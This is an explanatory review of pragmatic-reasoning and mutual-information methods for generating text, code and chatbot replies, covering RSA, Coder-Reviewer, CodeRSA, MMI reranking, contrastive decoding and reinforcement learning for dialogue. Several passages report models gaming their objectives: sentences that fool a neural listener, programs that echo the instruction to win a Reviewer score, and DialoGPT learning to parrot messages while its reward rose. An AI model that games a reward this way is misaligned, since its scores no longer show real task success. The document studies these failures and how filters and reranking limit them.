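Frank and Goodman tested RSA on 745 people online, each of whom saw one set of three objects and divided a 100-point bet among the possible answers. One group bet on the word that a speaker would use for a given object. Another bet on the object that a speaker meant by a given word. A third did the same for a word they didn't know, and their bets measured how much each object stood out, which the model used as its prior. Frank and Goodman fixed α at 1 and gave every word the same cost. The correlation between the model's predictions and the average bets was 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. Without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100, the correlation for listeners was 0.87.

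Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, argue that the correlation for listeners is weak evidence of pragmatic reasoning. In about a third of the original trials, the word applied to only one object, and in about 40% no reasoning could have settled the ambiguity. Only about 17% were like "blue" in the example, where thinking about the speaker favours one object. In three new experiments, RSA fitted listeners' choices no better than a literal listener model that also included which objects stood out.

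The evidence from the informative trials is mixed. One replication that Sikos and colleagues discuss used a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. After hearing "green", 64% of people chose the green circle, although it stood out least. With the measured prior, a literal listener would choose it 29% of the time, and RSA's pragmatic listener with α = 1 would choose it 38% of the time. After hearing "circle", 35% chose the green circle, compared with predictions of 17% and 24%. Both figures are higher than RSA predicts, so some of these people probably thought about the speaker. After "circle", though, most people chose the blue circle, which stood out most.

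The speaker is the part of RSA that matters for building informative systems, and the evidence for it is better. Sikos and colleagues agree that people acting as speakers chose informative words.

### Learned speakers and listeners

Outside such small games, nobody can list every sentence a speaker might say or write down what each one literally means. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, used neural networks for both. They used 10,020 clip-art scenes with ordinary captions to train a literal speaker to caption one scene at a time and a literal listener to tell which of two scenes a caption described.

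The task was to describe a scene so that a person could tell it apart from a similar one. If both scenes contain an owl in a hat, "the owl is wearing a hat" is true but doesn't help, while "the owl is sitting in the tree" does if only one scene has a tree. Andreas and Klein drew 100 captions from the literal speaker and kept the one that the literal listener scored highest.

They warned against maximising the listener's score alone. Neural classifiers give confident answers to some very odd inputs, so the search might find sentences that produce the right response from the listener but "no longer bear any resemblance to human language use". They therefore scored each caption d for the target scene r as

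(speaker's probability of d)^λ × (listener's probability of r)^(1−λ).

With λ = 0, only the listener's score counted, and the captions were the most accurate but less fluent. As λ grew, they became fluent but generic. For one pair of scenes, the chosen caption changed from "a hamburger on the ground" at λ = 0 to "the airplane is in the sky" at λ = 0.2. Andreas and Klein chose λ = 0.02. Human raters gave those captions an average fluency score of 4.8 out of 5, the same as the literal speaker's.

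A weight of 0.02 is a loose constraint, since a caption that raises the listener's confidence from 90% to 99% can be chosen even if the speaker model gives it a hundredth of its rival's probability. The weight was enough here partly because the literal speaker generated every candidate, so the search never reached the strange sentences that the warning was about.

In the final test, people saw two scenes and a caption and picked the scene that it described.

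| Captions from | All pairs | Pairs that differ in one object |
|---|---|---|
| Literal speaker | 64% | 53% |
| Earlier system trained to contrast images | 69% | 58% |
| Speaker that consults the listener | 81% | 68% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The listeners were human, so the gain can't come from quirks of the network used for scoring. On development data, accuracy rose from 66% with one candidate caption to 83% with 100, but only to 85% with 1,000.

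### Text that should preserve its input

Shen, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatically Informative Text Generation*, applied the same idea to tasks in which the output should contain most of the input. One task was to describe a restaurant from a list of facts. Given seven facts about Fitzbillies, an ordinary model called it a family-friendly coffee shop near the river but left out the English food, the low prices and the top customer rating.

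Shen and colleagues tried two remedies. In the reconstruction method, they trained a listener to recover the facts from a description, then chose among candidate descriptions by combining the listener's score with the original model's. The distractor method, which needed no separate listener, compared the true list of facts with one contrasting list and, at each step, favoured words that were more probable given the true list.

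The usual measure for this task is BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences between a system's text and human-written descriptions. Reconstruction raised the score from 66.52 to 68.60, and the distractor method raised it to 67.76. Combining two ordinary models gave only 65.93, so the gain did not come just from using a second network. Text generated with the reconstruction method also included every type of fact more often.

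The choice of distractor affected which details the text mentioned. When the distractor list lacked only the type of food, the share of descriptions that stated the type of food rose from 88% to 100%, but the share that said whether the place was family-friendly fell from 50% to 45%.

Restating is much less of a problem in this task than in following instructions, because the user wants a fluent restatement of the facts. It is more of a problem in summaries, which have to leave things out. Shen and colleagues tested both methods on news articles, with a system that selects sentences and then rewrites each one more briefly. In the rewriting step, the reconstruction listener's task was to recover the original sentence, and the distractor method used the previously selected sentence as the distractor.

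The gains were small. On ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with human summaries, the score rose from 40.88 to 41.23 with reconstruction and to 41.39 with the distractor. On METEOR, another overlap measure, the distractor method raised the score from 20.38 to 21.70, but copying the selected sentences unchanged scored 24.66. Because METEOR favours copying, it can't show whether a listener has made a summary better or only closer to its source, and Shen and colleagues did not ask people to judge the summaries.

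### Training the reasoning into the speaker

Scoring many candidates for every sentence is slow. Andreas and Klein tried training a new speaker to imitate the captions that their method selected, but it reached only 69% on development data, compared with 83% for the full method and 66% for the literal speaker. White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, had more success by training the speaker on the listener's score itself. They minimised

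−log L₀(target|sentence) + C(sentence),

where the cost rises with length. The listener had learned from existing descriptions and stayed fixed. Nothing in the formula rewards sentences for resembling human ones, so this comes close to the situation that Andreas and Klein had warned about.

White and colleagues used two games with three images each. One showed artificial pictures of coloured shapes. The other showed patches of colour and used about 46,000 rounds of human descriptions collected for *Colors in Context* (2017). To check that the speaker was not exploiting a single listener, they trained other listeners on separate parts of the data, using one to decide when to stop training and others for the final evaluation.

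On the colour patches, the evaluation listener picked the right patch 67% of the time when given an ordinary captioning model's descriptions, and 94% of the time when given the trained speaker's. The trained speaker scored highest, above even the human descriptions, but this shows only that a neural network interpreted its sentences more accurately. The speaker produced sentences as fast as an ordinary captioning model.

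However, its wording drifted from the human descriptions. A language model trained on those descriptions gave its words a lower average probability than the words of the captioning models or of a speaker that only reranked captions. White and colleagues could not tell whether the sentences were creative or malformed. Some departures are harmless, such as saying "blue" in the shapes game when the training sentences always said "blue shape".

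Separately trained listeners also understood the sentences, so the drift is not a private code with one particular listener. But those listeners were networks of the same kind, trained on the same kind of data, and no people took part in the evaluation, so it is unclear whether a person would have understood the sentences as well. Keeping the listener fixed at least stops it from adapting to the drift, as a co-trained listener could.

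### Choosing programs that explain their instruction

Programmers often have a language model write several programs for one instruction and then keep one. Running them on tests is a good way to choose, but there may be no reliable tests, and running unfamiliar code can be unsafe. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) lists three other ways to choose: by the model's probability for each program, by how similar the program is in meaning to the instruction, or by having a language model judge the programs.

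Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) found in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation* that ranking programs by probability favours very short ones, some of which do nothing. Dividing by the number of tokens to correct for length favours long, repetitive programs instead. Accuracy can fall as the number of candidates grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a bad program with a high score.

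Their remedy adds a listener. The "Coder" is the model's probability for the program y given the instruction x. For the "Reviewer", the same model sees the program first, and the score is the probability that it then gives to the instruction. The combined score is

log p(y|x) + log p(x|y).

By Bayes's rule, this equals log p(y|x) plus the pointwise mutual information, apart from a constant. It is a weighted form of MMI, which dialogue researchers had already used to rerank chatbot replies. Subtracting half of log p(y) from log p(y|x) gives a version of the score that doesn't need a Reviewer, but it generally did worse. The two versions would rank programs identically only if the model's probabilities were consistent with each other.

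### Echoes and trivial programs

Repeating the instruction in a comment can raise a program's Reviewer score without changing what the program does. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues added three bad programs to the candidates for each problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The Coder tended to favour an empty program with only a return statement, the length-corrected Coder a repetitive one that printed the numbers from 1 to 50 on separate lines, and the Reviewer one with only a comment that copied the instruction. The combined scores were less prone to each error, because a program has to do well on both parts.

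Zhang and colleagues also added three filters:

- They discarded empty programs and, for function-writing tasks, those that contained only "return" or "pass".
- They discarded programs that a standard compression tool could shrink to less than a quarter of their length.
- They removed comments and documentation from Python programs, blanked out printed messages and, for function-writing tasks, standardised function names.

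The table shows the percentage of problems the best Codex model solved when each method chose among 25 programs. HumanEval is another set of Python exercises. All the figures exclude programs that crashed.

| Score used to choose | HumanEval, unfiltered | HumanEval, filtered | MBPP, unfiltered | MBPP, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.0 | 49.2 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| Coder | 38.1 | 45.1 | 55.3 | 59.8 |
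| Coder, corrected for length | 59.7 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 60.5 |
| Reviewer | 57.7 | 61.2 | 55.8 | 59.5 |
| Coder and Reviewer | 53.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 | 64.4 |
| Coder and Reviewer, corrected for length | 61.5 | 62.5 | 60.8 | 61.6 |

Filtering improved the Reviewer's scores by about 3.5 points on each set, but improved random choice's scores by only about one. The Reviewer must therefore have been choosing bad programs more often than chance would. Zhang and colleagues switched all three filters off together, so the figures don't show how much of this was due to echoes.

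Across six datasets and eight models, the better of the two combined scores beat the better Coder score in 43 of 48 cases, by up to 17 percentage points. All five exceptions involved CodeGen models, which may have been worse at predicting instructions from programs.

The filter against echoes works because deleting a program's comments removes the restatement of the instruction without changing what the program does. Ordinary prose has no separate part that a filter could delete in this way.

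### Comparing programs with their rivals

Adding a listener does not always outweigh the preference for generic programs. *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation* (Cao, Apel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to multiply the first even and first odd number in a list. One candidate program did this correctly, and another multiplied two numbers it received as inputs. The Reviewer assigned the instruction a probability about 44,000 times as high given the correct program as given the generic one. But the Coder assigned the generic program a probability about 800,000 times as high as the correct one, so the generic program had the higher combined score.

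Their method, CodeRSA, treats the user as an RSA speaker and the instruction as an utterance to interpret. The model writes a description of what each of ten candidate programs does. These descriptions stand in for other things that the user could have said. CodeRSA then compares the programs in pairs. If I is the user's instruction and D(A) and D(B) are the descriptions of programs A and B, then A wins when

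log p(A|I) − log p(A|D(B)) > log p(B|I) − log p(B|D(A)).

A beats B if replacing B's description with the user's instruction helps A more than it helps B. The generic multiplication program fitted many of the descriptions about as well as it fitted the instruction, so it won only four of its nine comparisons, while the correct program won all nine. The final score adds a program's share of wins to its average log-probability across the instruction and all the descriptions, after putting both on the same scale.

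Cao and colleagues tested four open-weight models on three benchmarks. CodeRSA beat Coder-Reviewer in all 12 combinations, although in three of them the difference was not statistically significant in any of five runs. With Llama-3-8B on a stricter version of HumanEval, random choice solved 34.3% of the problems, the Coder 40.2%, Coder-Reviewer 44.5% and CodeRSA 47.8%. A perfect selector would have solved about 67%. With the code-specialised Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on a stricter version of MBPP, Coder-Reviewer solved 69.6%, fewer than random choice at 74.3%, while CodeRSA solved 83.5%.

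*Consensus-WUCS*, a method with no listener from *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (2023), came close to CodeRSA. It favours the program that has most in common with the other candidates, weighted by the model's confidence. It narrowly beat CodeRSA in two of the 12 combinations, both with the code-specialised model. In a separate analysis, CodeRSA did best when the candidates behaved differently from one another, and Consensus-WUCS did better when they behaved alike.

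Cao and colleagues also ran a more literal version of RSA, which compared all the descriptions at once. It did worse than CodeRSA in all four settings they tried and beat Coder-Reviewer in only two. They suspect this is because several descriptions are often paraphrases of one another, and the formula counts each as a separate alternative.

CodeRSA's pairwise comparisons are slow because the number of scores grows with the square of the number of candidates. In one test, CodeRSA took 3.16 seconds per problem, compared with 0.42 for Coder-Reviewer. Using Coder-Reviewer to pick the best five candidates first cut CodeRSA's time to 1.24 seconds and, in four settings, never lowered accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

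## Choosing chatbot replies by mutual information, from 2015

The score that Coder-Reviewer gives to programs comes from work on chatbots, where the problem was that replies were dull rather than wrong. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a neural network on 20 million pairs of film subtitles to predict each line from the one before it. Its top reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79. "Twenty-five" was much further down the list, at −1.64. The network also ranked "I don't know" first for "What is your name?" and "What are you doing?". On a test set of film dialogue, four stock phrases, including "Oh my god" and "I don't know what you are talking about", made up 32% of the network's replies.

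Only 0.45% of the film dialogue sentences used for training contained "I don't know", which is a lot for one phrase but far below 32%. It is still the most probable reply because the probability of specific replies is spread over many wordings. Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), adds that someone who sees only "I don't know" can hardly guess what the message was. This means the reply has almost no pointwise mutual information with the message.

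### Two versions of the score

Li and colleagues therefore subtracted part of the reply's general probability from its probability given the message. With S for the message and T for the reply, their first score is

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T).

With λ = 0 this is ordinary likelihood, and with λ = 1 it is the pointwise mutual information. Between those values, a larger λ penalizes common replies more heavily.

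Their second score follows from Bayes's rule, which gives

log p(T) = log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T).

Putting this into the first score produces

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T) − λ log p(S).

The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, so it cannot affect which one wins. Dropping it leaves

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T).

The new term, log p(S|T), is a listener's score for the true message. Li and colleagues used a second network as the listener, called a reverse model, and trained it on the same conversations with messages and replies swapped. With λ = ½, the two terms count equally, as in Coder-Reviewer.

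Li and colleagues trained every model by maximum likelihood and used MMI only to pick replies afterwards, whereas the speech researchers had used it as the training criterion. One reason was that this let them change λ without retraining.

### An example with three replies

Suppose a chatbot can answer a message with a generic reply, a specific reply or a copy of the message. The log-probabilities in the table are invented. The last four columns give the first score for different values of λ.

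| Reply | Given the message | Without the message | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | −10 | −11 | −10 | −4.5 | −1.2 | 1 |
| Specific | −25 | −45 | −25 | −2.5 | 11 | 20 |
| Copy of the message | −60 | −90 | −60 | −15 | 12 | 30 |

The generic reply is nearly as probable without the message as with it, so it gains little as λ rises. The specific reply overtakes it at λ = 0.44, where −25 + 45λ equals −10 + 11λ. The copy overtakes the specific reply at λ = 0.78, where −60 + 90λ equals −25 + 45λ. Between these values, the score favours the specific reply, as its designers wanted. Other messages would have other thresholds, so a λ that suits one message may be too low or too high for another.

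The second score gives the same ranking if the models are consistent with each other. Suppose the message has a log-probability of −32. To be consistent, the listener must assign it −31 given the generic reply, −12 given the specific one and −2 given the copy. With λ = 0.5, the second scores are then −20.5, −18.5 and −31, each 16 below the corresponding first score. In practice, separately trained networks aren't fully consistent, so the two scores can pick different replies.

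### Why both scores needed restrictions

The first score rewards a reply for being improbable in general, and ungrammatical sentences are very improbable. In theory, keeping λ below 1 should stop the system from choosing them. If a garbled sentence has nothing to do with the message, its probability is the same with and without the message, so its score is (1 − λ) log p(T), which is still very low. In practice, Li and colleagues found that the system tended to choose ungrammatical replies whose probability given the message was not low enough to rule them out. The score is a difference between two estimates, and neural networks are probably least reliable on sentences unlike anything in their training data. A string of nonsense that happened to get log probabilities of −60 with the message and −90 without it would beat the specific reply at the same λ as the copy does.

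Their remedy was to apply the subtraction only to the first K words:

log p(T|S) − λ × Σ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁), summed over k ≤ K.

The first words largely decide what kind of sentence follows, so penalizing them is enough to steer the system away from "I don't know". Bad grammar mostly appeared late in long replies, where the message had less influence and the network relied more on general patterns of English. Subtracting the score for those patterns did the most damage there. Li and colleagues also tried reducing the penalty gradually, but this worked no better than a sharp cut-off.

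The second score poses a different problem, because a system that writes one word at a time cannot compute log p(S|T) until the reply is complete, and there are too many possible replies to complete them all. Li and colleagues therefore generated a list of candidates by likelihood alone and used the reverse model only to rerank it. They built the list with beam search, which extends many partial replies in parallel and keeps the most probable ones, here 200, at each step. Both methods also accounted for reply length, and Li and colleagues chose the weights that maximised BLEU on a separate set of conversations.

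### Results on Twitter and film dialogue

For the main test, Li and colleagues trained on 23 million Twitter conversations from summer 2012 and generated replies for 2,114 others. The table also includes two older systems, trained on about 50 million conversations, that treat replying as translating a message into its answer. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences in the replies divided by the total word count.

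| System | BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone, beam search | 4.31 | 0.107 |
| Likelihood alone, always taking the likeliest next word | 4.51 | 0.148 |
| First score | 4.86 | 0.175 |
| Second score | 5.22 | 0.270 |
| Translation system | 3.60 | 0.351 |
| Translation system with neural reranking | 4.44 | 0.358 |

Both scores did better than likelihood, and the second more than doubled the variety of replies. The translation systems produced the most varied replies, but the simpler one had the lowest BLEU, so variety alone does not explain the improvement. All the BLEU scores are low because a good reply may share no words with the one a person wrote. The test conversations were also selected to favour interesting human replies, which puts dull replies from a system at a disadvantage.

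Five people then compared each pair of replies for 1,000 of the test messages. They preferred the second score's replies to those of every other system they saw. Its average advantage was 0.11 over likelihood with beam search and 0.29 over the simpler translation system, and both differences were statistically significant. But the instructions told them to prefer the reply that was more specific to the conversation, so they mainly judged the property the score was meant to increase. In a separate round without that instruction, seven people rated the overall quality of each of the second score's replies, and the average was 3.84 out of 5. Nobody rated the other systems this way, so it is unclear whether plain likelihood would have done worse.

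On film dialogue the first score did better than the second. BLEU rose from 1.28 with likelihood to 1.74 with the first score and 1.44 with the second, and distinct-2 rose from 0.014 to 0.066 with the first and 0.030 with the second. Li and colleagues attribute this to the candidate lists that likelihood produced, which were so full of stock phrases that the reverse model had little to choose from. *Teaching Machines to Converse* notes that candidates from beam search often differ only in punctuation or a word ending, and proposes lowering the scores of partial replies that are near-duplicates of a better one. It reports much higher BLEU on film dialogue, at 7.16 for likelihood, 7.60 for the first score and 8.26 for the second. The second score may have come out ahead because the candidate lists were more varied, though the dissertation does not test this.

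Some replies show that the score has little to do with whether a reply is correct. When asked how long it takes to learn a drill, the system trained on likelihood replied "I don't even know." The reply selected using the second score was "Like 2 weeks ago!!", which is about time but doesn't answer the question. For "How old are you?", the top candidates under the first score included "Twenty-eight.", "Five." and "Long."

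### Other explanations, and a later test

Likelihood may not be the only cause of dull replies. In *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, Jiang and de Rijke (2018) review too little randomness in the model, the wrong objective, and too weak a signal from the message as explanations, and add a fourth, overconfidence. They plotted a network's word probabilities during a generic reply and found that its confidence in its top choice kept growing as the sentence went on. They suggest penalising overconfidence during training, but did not test whether this makes replies less dull. They call the theory behind MMI elegant but object that it needs an extra model, a beam of 200, and weights that the network does not learn from its training data. Li and colleagues had found that a beam of 20 lowered BLEU only slightly and still gave 173 candidates on average, so the beam could be smaller.

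Reranking did less well with a stronger model. Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning*, trained the language model GPT-2 on conversations about Wikipedia topics, generated 50 replies to each message and ranked them with a reverse model. Reranking lowered BLEU from 0.78 to 0.65. They describe ranking by the reverse model's score alone (λ = 1), so this doesn't show that a smaller λ would have failed. Reranking was also a baseline for their own method, so they had little reason to tune it.

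### Why reranking limits the damage

In the three-reply example, the copy wins by a wide margin when λ is 1, but a reranker can choose it only if it is among the candidates. If the candidates are random samples from the model, the chance that N samples include a particular reply is at most N times that reply's probability. With natural logarithms, a log-probability of −60 is a probability of about one in 10²⁶, so even 200 samples would practically never include the copy. Beam search would include it only if it were among the most probable replies.

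The specific reply is also improbable, at about one in 70 billion. But a message has an enormous number of possible specific replies, only a few of which have to be on the list, whereas there are few ways to copy a message. The same procedure can therefore exclude copies and still find a specific reply. This also explains why reranking worked for DialoGPT when training on the same score did not.

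The protection is weaker if the original model tends to restate its input, as code models can do in comments. Generating more candidates also weakens it, but a short list may contain only stock phrases.

### The same contrast, one token at a time

Newer methods apply the first score at every token and don't need a list of finished replies. One of them, classifier-free guidance, began in image generation as a way to make pictures follow their captions more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to language models. At each step, the model predicts the next token w twice, once with the prompt c and once without it, and the two predictions combine as

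γ log p(w|c) − (γ − 1) log p(w).

Both terms also depend on the text so far, which the formula leaves out for brevity. Dividing by γ doesn't change which token scores highest, and gives log p(w|c) − λ log p(w) with λ = (γ − 1)/γ.

*Context-aware decoding*, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, uses the same contrast to make a model rely on a document it has been given. If x is the question and c the document, the score of token y is

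(1 + α) log p(y|c, x) − α log p(y|x),

so λ = α/(1 + α). The question appears in both terms, which makes this the conditional version of the 2015 score. Shi and colleagues cite the 2015 chatbot work as having the same intuition. The table converts between the three scales.

| λ | Guidance strength γ | Context-aware strength α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 3 | 2 |
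| 0.80 | 5 | 4 |

The match is exact only for the best token at a given step. When the model samples its tokens, a larger γ also concentrates probability on the top few, which the 2015 score does not do. Choosing the best token at each step may not produce the best whole reply. There is also no list of candidates from the unmodified model, so the output is not limited to text that model might have written.

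Modest strengths often improved accuracy. With γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B correctly predicted the last word of a passage 81.3% of the time on a standard test, up from 73.6%. Another test used documents in which the answer had been deliberately altered, and counted the altered answer as correct. With α = 1, LLaMA-30B's accuracy on this test rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that reads that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answers "Two" when asked how many it has won, because its training data predate the third win. Subtracting the prediction made without the document weakens that outdated answer.

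Researchers are also still trying to reduce dull wording. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026) favours tokens specific to the text so far by subtracting the model's predictions for a nearly empty input. It finds that no single choice of that input works best for every task.

Sanchez and colleagues also looked at which tokens the contrast favours. They gave a model the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France" and, at each step of the continuation, ranked the vocabulary by the difference between the two predictions. At several steps, the top five tokens were all forms of "dragon", which shows the pull toward keyword stuffing. The continuation was still sensible because each token's ordinary probability also counted. In it, the dragon landed on Notre Dame Cathedral and then circled Paris.

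### What happens when the strength is raised

For chatbots, Sanchez and colleagues contrasted a new system prompt, such as an instruction to reply sadly, with the model's default one, keeping the user's question in both. In 611 votes from 71 people, the share saying the guided reply followed the system prompt better peaked at 75%, at a guidance strength of γ = 3. People found the guided reply about as relevant to the user's question as the unguided one at that strength, but its relevance fell from γ = 4. The contrast did not reward relevance to the question, so the reply revealed more about the system prompt while answering the question less well.

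The useful range of guidance strengths was narrower for code. The smallest model tested solved 11.0% of HumanEval problems on the first try without guidance, 11.8% with γ = 1.1 and 8.6% with γ = 2. With 100 tries per problem, every guided setting did worse than no guidance, probably because guidance makes the attempts more alike. On arithmetic problems, strong guidance kept the answers in the right format but made more of them wrong.

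Shi and colleagues had found that raising α above 0.5 improved results further when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) tested strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with Llama 2 on another set of such conflicts, and every method it compared did best at 1.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, found much worse results on ordinary questions with reliable documents. With α = 1, the share of Natural Questions that Llama3-8B answered in exactly the expected words fell from 31.6% to 14.8%. Some answers missed the exact wording only because they were too long, but a score that gives partial credit for matching words also fell, from 47.7 to 30.7. Averaged over five benchmarks, all four models tested did worse with the contrast than without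 it. Shi and colleagues had reported a rise on Natural Questions at the same strength, from 22.3% to 33.6% with LLaMA-13B. The two studies used different models and set-ups, and the lower starting score in the earlier study may have left more for the contrast to correct.

The models failed in different ways. Jiang and colleagues asked which country has the most pyramids and supplied a document with the answer. Llama3-8B answered "Sudan" at a mild setting, but with α = 1 it copied the document's sentence word for word, including the estimated number of pyramids. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early and shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Mistral-7B produced rows of underscores and scraps of website boilerplate. Jiang and colleagues attribute all three failures to the subtracted term, which can exaggerate a small preference for continuing or stopping, or raise the scores of tokens to which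 the model gives almost no probability without the document. The underscores resemble the ungrammatical replies of 2015, and the copied sentence is an example of restating, in this case of the document. Both appeared at λ = 0.5, well below the threshold for copying in the invented example.

Increasing the strength sometimes helps. *CONCOR* (2026) compares contrastive methods meant to stop vision-language models from describing things that aren't in the picture. Tripling the strength raised accuracy from 77.5% to 83.2% with one method and from 83.1% to 87.2% with another, but lowered it from 81.5% to 77.2% with a third. Strength changes the size of the adjustment but not its direction, so increasing it helps only if the contrast already pushes toward the right answer most of the time.

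The contrast can favor a wrong answer when the model would give the right one without the document. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model correctly answered Michael Gambon, both without a document and with one that named Gambon. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the actor who had died. Mutual information measures what the document adds, which may be nothing when the answer is correct. The likely reason for the error is that an answer the model would give anyway has a high probability in the subtracted term, so the contrast penalizes it just as it penalizes "I don't know".

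### Switching the contrast off

Several remedies apply the contrast only at some steps. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) uses it only when the model is uncertain about the next word of a summary. Tao and Agrawal ignore the document when the predictions with and without it agree and the model is confident. When the model is confident in its prediction with the document, they use that prediction unchanged. They use the contrast only at the remaining steps, which they found were rare. Jiang and colleagues let the strength of the contrast go below zero at steps where the model is less confident with the document than without it, which moves the answer back toward what the model learned in training. When the document was wrong and the model had known the answer, this raised accuracy from at most about 5% to between 16% and 33%, depending on the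 model.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) keeps the contrast on but excludes any token whose probability under the normal prompt is too low, however much the contrast raises its score. Limiting the output to plausible tokens restores some of the protection that reranking gave. It should stop Mistral's underscores but would probably do less against Llama's copying, because once a model starts copying a sentence, each following word is easy to predict.

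## Training chatbots to make the message recoverable, from 2016

A reranker can only choose among replies that the chatbot already writes. To make the chatbot itself write more specific replies, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, turned the reverse model's score into a reward. For a message q and a reply a, the reward was

m = log p(a|q) / (length of a) + log p(q|a) / (length of q).

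The first term comes from an ordinary chatbot and the second from a reverse model. Both were trained on film subtitles by maximum likelihood and stayed fixed while the new chatbot trained. The new chatbot started as a copy of the ordinary one.

### From a score to a reward

Because the reverse model scores only complete replies, there is no direct way to tell the chatbot which word to change. Policy gradient methods get around this by trial and error. The chatbot samples a reply, and training then makes that whole reply more or less probable, depending on its score. Each sample changes the parameters in proportion to

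(m − b) × ∇ log p(a|q),

where ∇ log p(a|q) is the direction that makes the reply more probable, and b is a *baseline*, an estimate of the typical score. Log-probabilities are never positive, so without a baseline every sampled reply would become less probable, and good replies would gain only because bad ones lost more. Suppose the reward is the reverse model's score alone, and the samples are the generic and specific replies from the three-reply example, which score −31 and −12. With their average as the baseline, the generic reply gets −9.5 and the specific one +9.5. Li and colleagues trained another network to predict the baseline. Later chatbots used the average over samples.

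They also introduced the reward gradually. For a reply of T words, the chatbot learned the first L words by likelihood, as before, and only the remaining T − L by policy gradient, so at first it experimented only with the endings of replies. They then reduced L to zero.

In a second stage, two copies of the chatbot talked to each other for up to five turns. Half of the reward was still m. A quarter was for turns unlikely to draw one of eight dull replies, and a quarter was for not repeating the speaker's own previous turn. These conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average before becoming dull or repetitive, compared with 3.40 for reranking and 2.68 for plain likelihood. Judges preferred the new chatbot's five-turn conversations 72% of the time and the reranker's 12% of the time. For single replies, they preferred the new chatbot 40% of the time and the reranker 36%. Li and colleagues gave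 no results for a chatbot trained on m alone, so it is unclear how much the information term contributed.

They describe conversations that fell into a repeating loop, but not replies that copied the message. Their reward discourages copying in two ways. People rarely reply by repeating the message, so the first term of m is low for a copied reply. If both speakers copied each other, each would also soon be repeating itself, which the reward penalizes.

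### What a discriminator adds

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot on the listener bound itself, with a reverse model that was trained alongside it. Their method, adversarial information maximization (AIM), adds a *discriminator*, a network that learns to score human replies higher than the chatbot's, while the chatbot learns to close that gap. The information term rewards replies that fit one message better than others, and the discriminator rewards replies that resemble what a person would write to that message. If the chatbot started copying messages, the discriminator could in principle learn to score those replies lower, because people seldom copy. Zhang and colleagues gave the information term a weight of 0.1 and added a very small likelihood term to keep training stable.

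They also tried a two-way version, in which the reverse model has to write realistic messages from which the chatbot can recover the reply. The table shows results on 2,000 test messages from each of two sites.

| System | BLEU, Reddit | Distinct-2, Reddit | BLEU, Twitter | Distinct-2, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.85 | 0.153 | 0.64 | 0.084 |
| Reranking by MMI | 1.87 | 0.127 | 0.80 | 0.105 |
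| Discriminator without information term | 1.83 | 0.199 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AIM | 2.04 | 0.205 | 0.85 | 0.092 |
| Two-way AIM | 1.93 | 0.220 | 0.81 | 0.137 |

Most of AIM's gain in variety came from the discriminator. Adding the information term raised BLEU on both sites but barely changed variety on Reddit and lowered it on Twitter. Human judges saw much smaller differences. They found the two-way version more informative than reranking in 51.6% of comparisons, a statistically significant difference, and about equally relevant. They preferred it to human replies 38.5% of the time. Some replies were specific but made little sense. When asked "Why would he throw a lighter at you?", AIM replied "Though he didn't use a potato."

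### DialoGPT learns to repeat the message

A year later, Zhang and colleagues tried a similar reward on DialoGPT, a transformer they had built from GPT-2 and trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges. The reward was just the probability a reverse model assigned to the message given the reply. They report that the reward on validation data rose steadily, but that training easily ended in "a parroting model", which repeated the message.

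Their account is one paragraph long and has no figures. They do not report how high the reward rose, how soon the copying began, how many runs ended this way or which of the three model sizes they used. They left regularised training, which would limit how much training can change the chatbot, to future work. They went back to reranking for their results, and it raised distinct-2 from 26% to 46%.

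A rising score on validation data usually suggests that a model has learned something general instead of memorising its training examples. Here it gave no warning of copying, because copying works on new messages as well as those in the training data.

### Why earlier chatbots had not done this

Zhang and colleagues note that this kind of reward had not led to parroting in recurrent networks, older models that read text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. They hypothesise that transformers can become trapped in local optima because of their "strong model representation power". A local optimum is a solution that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall. Yet they also say that copying maximises the mutual information. If so, the chatbot was not trapped, because it had found the best solution to the problem it was given. The maximum is the same for a recurrent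 network, so the difference must come from which solutions training can reach, or from what else the reward contained.

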